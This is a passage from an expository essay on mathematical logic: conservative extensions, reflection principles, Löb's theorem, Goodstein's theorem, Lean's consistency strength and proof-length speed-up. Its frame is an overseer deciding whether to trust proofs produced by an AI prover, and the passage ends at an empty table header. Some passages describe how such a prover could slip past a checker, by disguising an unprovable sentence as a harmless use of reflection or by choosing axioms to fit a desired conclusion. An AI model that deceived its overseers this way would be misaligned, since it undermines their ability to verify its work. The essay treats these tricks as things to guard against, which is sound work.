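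Scholars agree less on whether Gödel also ruled out the aim of conservativity. Smoryński argued that the first incompleteness theorem alone rules it out, because a formalisation of all mathematics proves true Π1 sentences that its finitary part does not. Michael Detlefsen replied that Hilbert needed only "real-soundness", meaning that ideal mathematics never conflicts with real mathematics, though it may prove real sentences that real mathematics leaves open. This is a reasonable defence of Hilbert, but an overseer who accepts only B would still need a separate reason to believe any sentence that B leaves open.

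Simpson proposed WKL0 as a partial success for the programme. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, explains that this relies on William Tait's thesis that finitary reasoning coincides with what PRA can prove. Tait's thesis is widely but not universally accepted. Kreisel thought that finitary reasoning reaches as far as PA, and Ganea thinks that it stops short of PRA. Conservativity theorems show what one can safely add to a chosen base theory, but they don't settle which base theory deserves trust.

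Hilbert also valued ideal elements because they make proofs shorter and simpler. *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic* (2016) describes a 1975 paper in which Kreisel, Mints and Simpson pursued this idea by asking how far comprehensible proofs of theorems that don't mention infinite sets need to refer to such sets. An AI prover might use E to get shorter, simpler proofs, even if B is enough in principle.

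### The argument for accepting a proof

Nobody seems to have written out the corresponding argument for AI provers, but one can put it together from these results. It has four premises:

1. C is a sentence of B's language.
2. The AI system's proof of C is valid in E.
3. E is conservative over B for a class of sentences that contains C.
4. The theory in which someone proved premise 3 is trustworthy.

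Therefore B proves C.

A program can check premise 1 by reading C for both new symbols and old symbols with new meanings. If the conservativity theorem covers only a class of sentences, the program must also check C's form. For example, the theorem about WKL0 and PRA covers Π2 sentences. It doesn't apply to "only finitely many n have property P", where P is a checkable property, because this claim has the form "there is a bound b such that for all n > b, P fails", which is not Π2. If the prover finds an explicit bound, say a million, it can restate the claim as "for all n above a million, P fails". The theorem covers this version because it is Π1, and every Π1 sentence is also Π2.

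Premise 2 requires a checker for E. Someone who doubts that infinite sets exist can still use a checker for ACA0, because checking only compares strings of symbols with the axioms and rules. The overseer has to trust the checker's code but not the axioms. However, the code must contain exactly the axioms that the conservativity theorem is about. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) considers WKL, which is WKL0 with induction for every condition, including conditions that quantify over sets. WKL proves that PRA is consistent, which is a Π1 sentence that PRA does not prove. So a few extra induction axioms that most mathematicians would readily accept are enough to make the argument fail.

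If an AI system proposes its own theory E instead of using one that logicians have studied, premise 3 needs a new proof. Premise 4 requires that proof to be in a theory the overseer already trusts, ideally B. A proof in E itself that E is conservative over B is no safeguard, because if E is inconsistent, it proves every sentence of its language, including the claim that it is conservative.

The argument with Def(M) uses infinite models, but Taranovsky (2006), in a mailing-list post on Goodstein's theorem, notes that PRA proves that ACA0 is conservative over PA. *Classical Predicative Logic-Enriched Type Theories* likewise states that Shoenfield's proof can be formalised in PRA. PA can prove everything that PRA can, so an overseer who trusts PA needs no stronger theory to establish conservativity.

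Newer conservativity results can require more trust. *Lévy-Montague reflection is $\Pi^1_1$-conservative over $\mathsf{WKL}_0$* (2026) adds to WKL0 a family of axioms adapted from set theory and shows that the resulting theory is still conservative over PRA for Π2 sentences. The paper proves that PRA can establish this if we also assume that full second-order arithmetic proves no false sentence of the form "there is an n with this checkable property". Full second-order arithmetic is ACA0 with comprehension for every condition, including those that quantify over sets. Someone who trusts only PRA has no obvious reason to believe the assumption, so for them the argument is incomplete until there is a proof from weaker assumptions.

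If a program can recognise both E-proofs and B-proofs, then the conservativity theorem "for every E-proof of a sentence in the class, there is a B-proof of the same sentence" is itself a Π2 sentence. We therefore only need to trust that the theory used to prove it is right about Π2 sentences.

### From "B proves C" to C

The argument concludes that B proves C, which is not quite the same as concluding C. One way to establish C is to produce the proof in B. For WKL0 and PRA, Eastaugh describes a function constructed by Wilfried Sieg that turns any WKL0 proof of a Π2 sentence into a PRA proof. An overseer who applies this function and runs a PRA checker on the output no longer has to rely on the conservativity theorem. If the theorem or the conversion program were wrong, the checker would reject the output.

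If the conversion would take too long, the overseer has to reason "B proves C, so C is true". Eastaugh reports an objection by John Burgess to this step in Simpson's use of WKL0. PRA can prove that every Π1 theorem of WKL0 is also a theorem of PRA, but it cannot prove that every Π1 theorem of PRA is true, because applying that claim to the sentence "0 = 1" would prove PRA's own consistency. A finitist can therefore accept the result of each conversion, but has no finitary proof that WKL0 is reliable in general.

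This hardly matters for a human overseer, since anyone who relies on PRA presumably believes its theorems. It matters more for an automated overseer that is allowed to assert only what it has proved in B. Even after establishing that a B-proof of C exists, such a system may be unable to assert C without having that proof.

If E is conservative over B for a class of sentences that contains "0 = 1", then E is consistent provided B is, because if E proved 0 = 1, B would prove it too. PRA, RCA0 and WKL0 are therefore either all consistent or all inconsistent, though the theorem does not show which.

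Conservativity also doesn't establish whether E's new axioms are true. Suppose an AI system adds to PA a predicate H, with the comment that H(n) means "program number n halts", and the axiom "for all n, H(n)". The extension is conservative, because we can interpret H as true of every number. But the axiom is false under the meaning given in the comment, since some programs run forever. A proof of "H(17)" in this extension is therefore no evidence that program 17 halts, although any conclusion that doesn't mention H is safe because it is already provable in PA.

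False axioms can also be conservative when their vocabulary has a fixed meaning. *On Maximum Conservative Extensions* (2013) presents a proof that one can add some false sentence about sets of numbers to ACA0 without proving any new sentences of the form "every set X meets an arithmetic condition". Arithmetic sentences are a special case of this form, so PA still proves every arithmetic sentence that follows from ACA0 and the false axiom.

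### No general test for conservativity

No program can read the axioms of B and E and always decide correctly whether E is conservative. Let B be PA, and let E be PA plus an axiom S written in PA's language. If PA proves S, the axiom adds no new theorems, so E is conservative. Otherwise, S is itself a new theorem in PA's language, so E is not conservative. Deciding whether E is conservative therefore requires deciding whether PA proves S, and no algorithm can do this for every S.

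In this case one can at least confirm a positive answer by finding a PA proof of S. Deciding conservativity for a class of sentences can be harder. *On Maximum Conservative Extensions* shows that, over certain theories related to RCA0, identifying conservative sentences is "Π2 complete", which means it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary Π2 sentence is true. No search procedure can confirm all the positive answers to such a problem, or all the negative ones.

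A checker that accepts only conservative extensions must therefore reject some of them. It can limit additions to an approved form, as proof assistants do with definitions. It can also accept a fixed list of theories that logicians have already proved conservative, or require the prover to supply a proof of conservativity with each new theory. The last option is the most flexible, and an AI prover could in principle write these proofs. The checker would then also need a formal definition of "proof in E", and a mistake in that definition could make the conservativity proof useless.

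### Combining safe extensions

Two extensions can each be conservative and still contradict each other. Let c be a new constant. Adding the axiom "c = 0" to PA gives a conservative extension, and so does adding "c = 1", because each axiom simply defines c. Together, the two axioms prove 0 = 1. A conflict like this could easily happen if two AI agents worked separately and a third merged their files, or if a checker approved each extension against B alone without recording what it had already admitted.

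Renaming one of the constants solves the problem here because of a general result. If E₁ and E₂ are both conservative over B and share no new symbols, then the theory with all the axioms of both is also conservative over B. The proof uses Craig's interpolation theorem. If P implies Q by logic alone, the theorem provides a formula I such that P implies I, I implies Q, and I contains only non-logical symbols that occur in both P and Q.

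- Suppose E₁ and E₂ together prove C, a sentence of B's language. The proof uses only finitely many axioms. Let A₁ be the conjunction of those from E₁, and A₂ the conjunction of those from E₂.
- Then A₁ implies "if A₂ then C". The interpolation theorem provides a sentence I between the two. Any symbol in I occurs on both sides, so I contains no new symbols.
- E₁ proves A₁ and therefore I. Since E₁ is conservative, B proves I.
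- E₂ proves A₂ and therefore "if I then C". Since E₂ is conservative, B proves this too.
- So B proves C.

By a related result, Robinson's joint consistency theorem, two theories can contradict each other only if some sentence in their shared language is provable in one and refutable in the other. In the clash over c, that sentence is "c = 0", which is in the shared language because both theories use c.

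In *Craig's Interpolation Theorem formalised and mechanised in Isabelle/HOL*, Ridge describes interpolation as mainly a result about the modularity of definitions and lemmas. His proof is constructive, so it contains an algorithm that builds the interpolant from a given proof. However, his proof system has no rule for using lemmas, so one would first have to remove them from an ordinary proof, which can make it much longer. An overseer who only wants to know that the combined theory is conservative doesn't have to compute the interpolant.

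The result is even easier to prove for model-conservative extensions. We can take any model of B, interpret E₁'s symbols so that its axioms are true, and then do the same for E₂. The two steps don't conflict because E₁ and E₂ share no new symbols.

Extensions with disjoint vocabularies can still contradict each other if they are conservative only for a class of sentences, because the sentence I may fall outside that class. For example, the continuum hypothesis is the claim that there is no size of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Adding either the hypothesis or its negation to ZF with the axiom of choice yields no new theorems of arithmetic. Neither addition introduces a new symbol, so there is nothing to rename, but the two contradict each other.

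The other problem arises with infinite families of axioms, such as induction. Suppose E₁ adds a function g to PA, E₂ adds a function h, and each includes induction for conditions that mention its own function. Their combined axioms do not include induction for conditions that mention both g and h. A proof that uses both functions may need these mixed axioms, but the interpolation argument doesn't cover them. As with a single Skolem function, adding them is conservative if PA can define g and h. Otherwise, conservativity requires a separate argument.

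Building extensions in sequence avoids both traps. If E₁ is conservative over B, and E₂ extends E₁ and is conservative over E₁, then E₂ is conservative over B. The prover must then show that each addition is conservative over everything already in the library, not just over the original theory.

### New rules and "tonk"

A prover can add rules of inference as well as axioms, and here too the test is whether anything new follows in the old language. The standard warning is a connective that the philosopher Arthur Prior invented in 1960. He introduced "tonk" by means of two rules:

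- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

The first rule resembles a rule for "or", and the second resembles a rule for "and". Together they let us infer any B from any A. For example, from 0 = 0 we get "0 = 0 tonk 0 = 1" by the first rule, and then 0 = 1 by the second. Prior was arguing against the idea that we can give a connective its meaning just by stating rules for its use.

Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that rules for a new connective always add to an existing account of what follows from what. He held that they are legitimate only if they are conservative over that account, meaning that any new inference they permit must involve the new connective. The rules for "and" pass this test, but those for "tonk" fail because they permit the inference from 0 = 0 to 0 = 1, neither of which contains "tonk". Belnap also asked whether the rules determine a single connective, much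 as one asks whether a definition gives its symbol only one meaning.

On this view, whether a rule is acceptable depends on the rules already in the system. The constructive logic of "if" does not prove the formula "if (if (if A then B) then A) then A". Adding "not" with the usual classical rules, one of which leads from "not not A" to A, makes the formula provable, even though "not" doesn't appear in it. The same rules are conservative over the classical logic of "if", which already proves the formula. A checker for constructive logic would therefore be right to reject these rules, though a classical checker can safely admit them.

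Romero Rodríguez recalls Belnap's remark that the rules for "tonk" may be compatible with other notions of consequence. The argument from A to B needs two steps, so it fails if inferences can't be chained together. Ordinary proof checkers allow chaining, because they let each line of a proof serve as a premise for later lines. If such a checker admitted the rules for "tonk", every sentence would have a proof a few lines long.

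## Theories that prove more than the checker's own theory

Many non-conservative extensions are respectable theories, unlike the rules for "tonk", which are useless because they prove everything. These theories prove true sentences in the checker's own language that the checker's theory cannot prove at any length, so their proofs of those sentences cannot be translated into proofs in the checker's theory. To accept such a sentence, the overseer has to believe something about the extended theory.

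### Goodstein's theorem

We can write any positive whole number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, then the exponents of the exponents, and so on. For example, 266 = 2^8 + 2^3 + 2, which becomes 2^(2^(2 + 1)) + 2^(2 + 1) + 2. We call this the complete base-2 form. The same method works in other bases, where each power can be multiplied by a number smaller than the base.

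The Goodstein sequence for m begins with m. For the second term, write m in complete base 2, change every 2 to a 3, and subtract 1. For the third, write the result in complete base 3, change every 3 to a 4, and subtract 1. The base goes up by 1 at every step, and the sequence ends if it reaches 0.

Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the second term is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, the third is 4 − 1 = 3, and the rest are 2, 1 and 0. Starting from 4, the sequence climbs:

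| Base | Term | Complete form | Base replaced with ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 1 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5^2 + 2·5 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6^2 + 6 + 5 | ω^2·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7^2 + 7 + 4 | ω^2·2 + ω + 4 |

Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. According to Kirby and Paris (1982), *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, the sequence starting at 4 takes 3·2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

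The proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω^2, ω^ω and so on. Every non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, so every descending sequence of ordinals must end.

- Replace the base with ω in the complete form of each term, as in the last column of the table.
- Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't affect the ordinal, because the base turns into ω either way.
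- Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller, because we compare ordinals in this notation just as we compare numbers written in the same base.
- The ordinals therefore go down at every step, even while the terms go up. They cannot go down forever, so the sequence ends, and it can only end at 0.

PA can state the theorem as a Π2 sentence: for every m there is a k such that term k of the sequence for m is 0. This means that a program that computes the sequence until it reaches 0 will halt on every input. But Kirby and Paris proved that PA cannot prove this. If an AI system wrote the program and proved that it always halts, a PA checker could not accept that proof or any other proof of the same claim.

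PA proves each case, because each is a finite computation, but no single PA proof covers all of them. The proof of a case doesn't have to carry out the computation. Kirby and Paris show that PA with restricted induction axioms can prove the cases for all starting numbers up to a certain size, and that allowing more complex induction axioms raises this limit.

*Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) uses Gerhard Gentzen's work from the 1930s to explain why Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. The proof of the theorem uses ordinals below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can encode these ordinals as numbers and compare them. Gentzen assigned one of them to each PA proof and gave a procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If there is no infinite descent below ε₀, this cannot continue forever, so PA is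 consistent. Rathjen shows that such descending sequences can be slowed down until they match Goodstein sequences. Goodstein's theorem therefore implies that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

Kirby and Paris used nonstandard models to show that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. *A short proof of two recently discovered independence results* (Cichon, 1983) instead uses known facts about how fast computable functions grow. The number of steps in the Goodstein sequence for m grows faster than any function PA can prove is defined for all inputs.

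Goodstein nearly found a result of this kind in 1944. His version of the theorem lets the base rise by any amount at each step, and Rathjen reports that Goodstein claimed in a draft that it was unprovable in number theory. The logician Paul Bernays pointed out that number theory could not state the theorem, because it is about all infinite sequences of bases. Goodstein removed the claim, although number theory can state, but not prove, a version about primitive recursive sequences.

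### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

For any theory T whose axioms a program can recognise, let Con(T) be the sentence "no number encodes a T-proof of 0 = 1". It is Π1, because a program can check any given number. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove Con(T). In outline:

- Gödel constructed a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G".
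- Suppose T proved G. A program could confirm that proof, so T would also prove "T proves G", which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G.
- T can formalise this argument, so T proves "if Con(T), then G".
- If T proved Con(T), it would prove G, and we have just seen that a consistent T does not.

Hilbert hoped for a finitary proof that infinitary mathematics is consistent. But a formal system for all of mathematics includes finitary reasoning, so it would contain any such proof and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistency proof for such a theory has to use something the theory lacks. Gentzen's consistency proof for arithmetic uses the principle that there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀, and is otherwise finitary.

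The theorem also limits the assurance an overseer can get. If E includes B, then Con(E) implies Con(B), since any contradiction in B is also one in E. So if B is consistent, it cannot prove that E is, however skilled the prover.

### A small step beyond ACA0

ACA0 has an induction axiom for sets only. ACA adds one for every condition in the language, including those that quantify over sets, which is enough to prove Con(PA).

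- Call a set X a truth record of level n if it contains exactly the true PA sentences with at most n logical symbols. We can state this without already having a concept of truth, by requiring for instance that "not A" is in X exactly when A is not.
- There is a truth record of level 0, and arithmetical comprehension turns one of level n into one of level n + 1.
- By induction, there is a truth record of every level. The condition "there is a truth record of level n" quantifies over sets, so ACA has this induction axiom and ACA0 does not.
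- We can now say that a PA sentence is true if it belongs to a truth record. PA's axioms are true and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so by another induction, on the number of lines in a proof, every PA theorem is true.
- The sentence 0 = 1 is false, so PA does not prove it.

ACA0 can prove that there is a truth record of a particular level, such as 5 or 5,000, but it cannot prove that there is one for every level n. The argument with Def(M) does not work for ACA, because in a nonstandard model a condition that quantifies over sets may define a collection that is not in Def(M), and induction can fail for that collection.

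Much less induction is enough to prove more than PA. Instead of adding sets to PA, we can add a predicate for truth, with axioms such as "the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not". The resulting theory is conservative over PA as long as its induction axioms don't mention truth. *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (2018) explains that with full induction for conditions that mention truth, the theory has the same arithmetic theorems as ACA. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (Wcisło and Łełyk, 2017) proves that conservativity already fails if we add induction only for those conditions whose quantifiers have explicit bounds. Similarly, *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025) points out that in set theory, NBG can define truth for the sentences of ZF but cannot prove ZF consistent, and attributes this to a lack of induction.

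Few mathematicians would notice themselves moving from ACA0 to ACA. *Induction, more or less* argues that anyone who accepts ACA0 as a cogent theory has no reason to reject ACA. That seems right for someone who believes the sets in ACA0 exist. Someone who believes only in PA, and uses ACA0 as a convenient way to find PA theorems, has a reason to stop at ACA0, because it is conservative over PA and ACA is not.

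### Reflection principles and Löb's theorem

Anyone who believes PA's axioms presumably believes its theorems as well, and therefore believes that PA is consistent. Reflection principles turn this confidence into axioms:

- Consistency: PA does not prove 0 = 1.
- Local reflection: for each sentence S, "if PA proves S, then S".
- Uniform reflection: for each property φ, "for all n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)".

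Consistency is the instance of local reflection for the sentence 0 = 1, so none of consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection is conservative over PA. Uniform reflection also yields Goodstein's theorem. PA proves that, for each starting number, it has a proof that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and uniform reflection then gives the result for all starting numbers.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove about its own soundness. PA proves "if PA proves S, then S" only when it already proves S. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

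- Suppose PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", but does not prove S. Let T be PA with the extra axiom "not S". T is consistent, since otherwise PA would prove S.
- T proves "not S", so it also proves that PA does not prove S.
- But "PA does not prove S" amounts to Con(T), because a contradiction in T would give a PA proof of S. So T proves its own consistency, which is impossible.

The automated overseer described earlier may assert only what it has proved in B. It has established that B proves C, but it doesn't have the proof. To assert C, it needs the sentence "if B proves C, then C", and by Löb's theorem B proves that sentence only if B proves C. Proving the sentence is no shortcut, because a more explicit form of Löb's argument converts any proof of it into a method for proving C. The designers can add the reflection principle to B, but this produces a stronger theory, about which the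 same question arises.

### Adding reflection again and again

Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ with the axiom Con(T₀), let T₂ be T₁ with the axiom Con(T₁), and so on. Let T_ω have the axioms of all these theories, let T_(ω+1) add Con(T_ω), and continue through the ordinals. Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939 and showed that every true Π1 sentence has a proof at stage ω + 1 if we choose a suitable description of the theories. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that adding uniform reflection at each stage, instead of consistency, makes every true arithmetic sentence provable.

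This result depends on how the theory is described, so it is not a way around Gödel's incompleteness theorems. To prove a true Π1 sentence S, Turing describes the theory at stage ω by a program that lists its axioms while searching for a counterexample to S. If the program found one, it would add the theory's own consistency statement, which would make the theory inconsistent. Since S is true, this never happens, and the axioms are the usual ones. The next stage adds the axiom that the theory described in this way is consistent. S follows, because the theory would be inconsistent if S were false. But nobody can tell whether the theory is consistent without knowing whether S is true.

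An AI prover could use the same trick to disguise a sentence it cannot prove as a harmless use of reflection. The overseer would have to examine how the prover describes its theories as well as how many times it has added reflection.

With natural descriptions, progressions can measure a theory's strength. The measure is the number of times one has to add consistency to a weak theory of arithmetic, one that proves that towers of exponentials exist, to reach the Π1 theorems of the stronger theory. *Pi^0_1 ordinal analysis beyond first order arithmetic* (2012) gives ε₀ for PA and ε₀·2 for PA with Con(PA), where ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on are the solutions of ω^x = x in increasing order. *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth* (2019) gives ε with subscript ε₀ for ACA, so full induction for sets adds far more than the consistency of PA.

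### Accepting a theorem on condition

Even when B cannot prove C, a checker can confirm that a given text is an E-proof of C. This check is a finite computation, and PA can prove the outcome of any finite computation, so PA proves "E proves C". The overseer can then accept C if E is trustworthy. How much the overseer must trust E depends on the form of C.

If C is Π₁, it is enough that E is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. As with Hilbert's ideal propositions, if a Π₁ sentence is false, E can refute it by verifying a counterexample through calculation. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, apply this to program safety, where C is the claim that no run of a given program causes a violation, and a counterexample is a single harmful run.

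PA can carry out this argument too. Combined with "E proves C", it gives a PA proof of "if E is consistent, then C". The overseer gets an ordinary PA theorem with a single hypothesis, and its proof is not much longer than a record of the checker's work on the original. (Nobody seems to have proposed this as a format for AI-generated proofs, but the logic is standard.)

Kang and Kim point out that this exchanges one unproved Π1 sentence for another. The exchange is usually a good one, because each new program needs its own safety claim, whereas all proofs in a standard theory rely on the same claim that the theory is consistent, and people have had a long time to look for a contradiction.

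A consistent theory can prove false Π2 sentences. Let E be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, E is consistent if PA is. Suppose a program searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and halts when it finds one. E proves that the program halts, but if PA is consistent, the program runs forever.

To trust E's proofs of Π2 sentences, we need E to be Σ1-sound, meaning that it proves no false sentence of the form "there is an m with this checkable property". Suppose E proves "for every n there is an m such that P(n, m)". Then for each particular n, E proves "there is an m such that P(n, m)". If E is Σ1-sound, all these sentences are true, and so is the original. Trusting a certificate that a program always finishes therefore requires a stronger assumption about E than trusting a certificate that it never does harm.

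### How strong Lean's theory is

Lean's theory is far stronger than PA, and we need inaccessible cardinals to describe how much stronger. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by taking power sets or unions of fewer sets than the cardinal itself. The sets built below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy the axioms of ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. So ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal proves that ZFC is consistent.

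Lean arranges its types in a series of universes, each contained in the next. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to build models of set theory inside a type theory of this kind, and Mario Carneiro constructed a set-theoretic model of Lean's theory in 2019. Together, these results show that Lean's theory is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean's theory and this set theory agree on every sentence about numbers and sets of numbers, which is the language of ACA0. A mathematician who accepts the set theory can therefore accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, that for every a there is a b such that a + b and a + b + 2 are both prime. Knowing only that Lean is consistent would not settle the conjecture, because it is Π2.

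A set-theoretic proof can use only finitely many inaccessible cardinals, so one of Werner's models inside Lean satisfies its conclusion. The remaining step is to show that the model's natural numbers and sets of numbers match Lean's own, which Bresolin and Mamino checked in Lean. This step is necessary because Lean can also construct a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" is true. Such a model contains a nonstandard "number" that, within the model, encodes a contradiction. In the other direction, Carneiro's model translates Lean's theorems into set theory. Bresolin and Mamino suggest that this translation could be used to build an automatic translator from Lean to a set-theoretic proof assistant, though they are unsure whether it would be practical.

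Even a small part of Lean can prove that ZF is consistent. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) does this in Lean with only two universes above the universe of propositions, and without choice. This fragment is much stronger than one might expect, because the usual way to get ZF's replacement axiom in type theory needs choice or something like it. The formal proof runs to about 2,000 lines, and Lean's list of axioms for it is empty, since excluded middle (the law that every proposition is true or false) is a hypothesis of the theorem. An empty list therefore doesn't show that a result stays within ZF, let alone PA, because the list doesn't cover Lean's built-in rules for types, which are the source of the strength here.

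Lean can prove Goodstein's theorem, which PA cannot. But an overseer who trusts only PA should treat a Lean certificate for a Π1 theorem as conditional on Lean's consistency, and one for a Π2 theorem, such as Goodstein's, as conditional on Lean's Σ1-soundness.

### Judging axioms by their consequences

B cannot prove that a non-conservative theory is consistent, so the case for trusting one must rest on other evidence, such as what the theory proves. In 1947 Gödel argued that an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and shed so much light on its field, that we should accept it much as we accept a well-established physical theory. Every Π1 theorem of E is a prediction about every number, which a single failed calculation would refute. Proofs in B sometimes confirm such theorems later. New axioms can also greatly shorten proofs of theorems B already proves. It would be odd to hold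 new axioms to a stricter standard than PA, since our confidence in PA also rests partly on nobody having found a contradiction in it.

The evidence is limited, however, because the shortest contradiction in a theory may be far longer than any proof people have written. Gottlob Frege had worked with his axioms for years before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

A more basic difficulty is that false axioms can pass every test. If PA is consistent, then adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a theory whose Π1 theorems are all true. Its false theorems are claims that numbers with certain properties exist, and no finite search can rule those numbers out. Testing a theory's consequences can give us reason to think it is consistent, and so to believe its Π1 theorems, but much less reason to believe its proofs that programs halt. To believe those, we need some reason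 to think the axioms are true, such as a convincing picture of what they describe.

It also matters who proposes the axioms. ZFC's record is impressive partly because thousands of people used it for their own purposes. An AI system that needs C can search for an axiom that implies C and also has many attractive consequences, so those consequences are weak evidence for the axiom. Kang and Kim require the formal system to be fixed before anyone chooses the statement, because otherwise one could pick a system to suit any statement. An overseer can enforce this by publishing a short list of acceptable theories before the prover starts, and by treating any other axiom as an explicit hypothesis of the theorem.

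## How much longer proofs become without the added concepts

If E is conservative over B, every conclusion in B's language that an AI system proves in E also has a proof in B. But the B-proof may be too long for any computer to store. Logicians have worked out how much longer it can be for many pairs of theories, and the increase ranges from modest to enormous.

### Measuring proofs

The size of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Counting lines is also common but can mislead, because a line can be very long. The formula T₄₀ fits on one line, but plain replacement gives it more than a trillion symbols. An overseer cares most about checking time, which in ordinary proof systems is at most polynomial in the size. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlák (1998) treats polynomial-time checking as a requirement for any formal notion of proof. He compares the memory a checker needs to the smallest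 blackboard that would suffice to present the proof, since each lemma has to stay on the board until its last use.

The choice of proof system has little effect on proof length as long as the system allows lemmas, because programs can translate between the usual systems in polynomial time, but the choice of theory can have a huge effect. A theory E has speed-up over a theory B if some sentences have much shorter proofs in E than in B. Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020), in *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size*, distinguish two extremes. At one extreme, a program converts every E-proof of a sentence in some class into a B-proof in polynomial time. At the other, the speed-up is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the growth in proof length.

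The function defined by t(0) = 1 and t(n + 1) = 2^t(n) illustrates such growth. Its next values are t(1) = 2, t(2) = 4, t(3) = 16 and t(4) = 65,536, and t(5) has 19,729 digits.

### Removing the lemmas from a proof

Growth on this scale already occurs in pure logic if we forbid lemmas. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in pure logic can be rewritten without them. The use of a lemma is called a cut, so this is the cut-elimination theorem. Suppose we have two premises about some property P:

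- Start: P(0).
- Step: for all x, if P(x) then P(x + 1).

To prove P(4), we can first use Step twice to prove the lemma "for all x, if P(x) then P(x + 2)". Applying the lemma to 0 gives P(2), and applying it to 2 gives P(4). Gentzen's method removes the lemma as follows.

1. The main argument uses the lemma twice. Give each use its own copy of the lemma's proof.
2. Each copy now serves a single value of x, so we can specialise it. The first copy proves "if P(0) then P(2)", and the second proves "if P(2) then P(4)".
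3. Each of these is still a small lemma. Break it into its parts by feeding P(0) directly into the first copy, which yields P(2), and P(2) into the second, which yields P(4).
4. What remains is a chain of four applications of Step, to 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The copying happens in the first step. Carbone and Semmes, in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, trace it to a rule called contraction, which allows two uses of the same assumption to count as one. The rule has a large effect on proof length, even though it looks logically trivial.

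We saved nothing by using a single lemma here, but lemmas can build on each other. Let Lₖ be the lemma "for all x, if P(x) then P(x + 2^k)". Two applications of each lemma prove the next, so after 20 applications we have L₁₀, and one more gives P(1,024). Without lemmas, we need 1,024 applications of Step.

This growth is only exponential. To get a tower, we need lemmas whose statements become more complex. Let P₀ be P, and let Pₖ₊₁(x) mean "for every y, if Pₖ(y) then Pₖ(y + 2^x)". Suppose Pₖ is true of 0, and true of x + 1 whenever it is true of x. Then the same goes for Pₖ₊₁:

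- Pₖ₊₁(0) means that we can go from Pₖ(y) to Pₖ(y + 1), which we have just assumed.
- If Pₖ₊₁(x) is true, we can go from Pₖ(y) to Pₖ(y + 2^x). Doing this twice adds 2^(x + 1), so Pₖ₊₁(x + 1) is true.

Taking y = 0 also shows that Pₖ₊₁(x) implies Pₖ(2^x). So from Pₙ(1) we get Pₙ₋₁(2), then Pₙ₋₂(4), then Pₙ₋₃(16), and so on down to P(t(n)). Each definition mentions the previous one twice, but the trick that shortened T₄₀ works here too, so the size of the whole proof is polynomial in n. Friedman (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, estimates that such a proof for a tower of eight 2s would take about ten pages of ordinary mathematical text.

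He adds that a proof without lemmas would not fit into the solar system. Pudlák's survey shows why. A lemma-free proof can use Step only through particular instances, such as "if P(7) then P(8)". If it leaves out the instance for some k below t(n), we can interpret P(x) as "x is at most k". Then Start and all the instances in the proof are true, but P(t(n)) is false, so the proof cannot be valid. A lemma-free proof of P(t(n)) therefore needs at least t(n) instances of Step.

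Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov proved the first lower bounds of this kind, both published in 1979. These match the upper bound, since cut elimination produces a proof whose length is at most a tower of height proportional to the nesting depth of the formulas in the original proof. *Cut Elimination In Situ* (Buss, 2013) gives a sharper bound, in which the height depends only on how many times "for all" and "there exists" alternate in the lemmas. This agrees with the example, where every Lₖ has a single "for all" and the growth was exponential. In Pₖ, by contrast, the quantifiers become more deeply nested as k increases.

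Even without quantifiers, lemmas can make proofs exponentially shorter. By the pigeonhole principle, if n + 1 balls go into n boxes, some box contains at least two balls. For any given n, one can write this using only "and", "or" and "not". Carbone and Semmes report that the resulting sentences have proofs of polynomial size with lemmas, but that all their proofs without lemmas are exponentially long.

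Few people would build a checker that forbids all lemmas, but the example matters because a B-checker often forbids those that B's language cannot express.

### Conservative extensions compared

Kołodziejczyk and colleagues note that the best-known conservative extensions in arithmetic typically have either tower-sized speed-up or at most polynomial speed-up. The table lists some important cases. IΣ₁ is PA with induction only for conditions of the form "there is an m such that a checkable fact holds", and RCA0* is a version of RCA0 with even less induction.

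| Extended theory | Base theory | Sentences | Growth |
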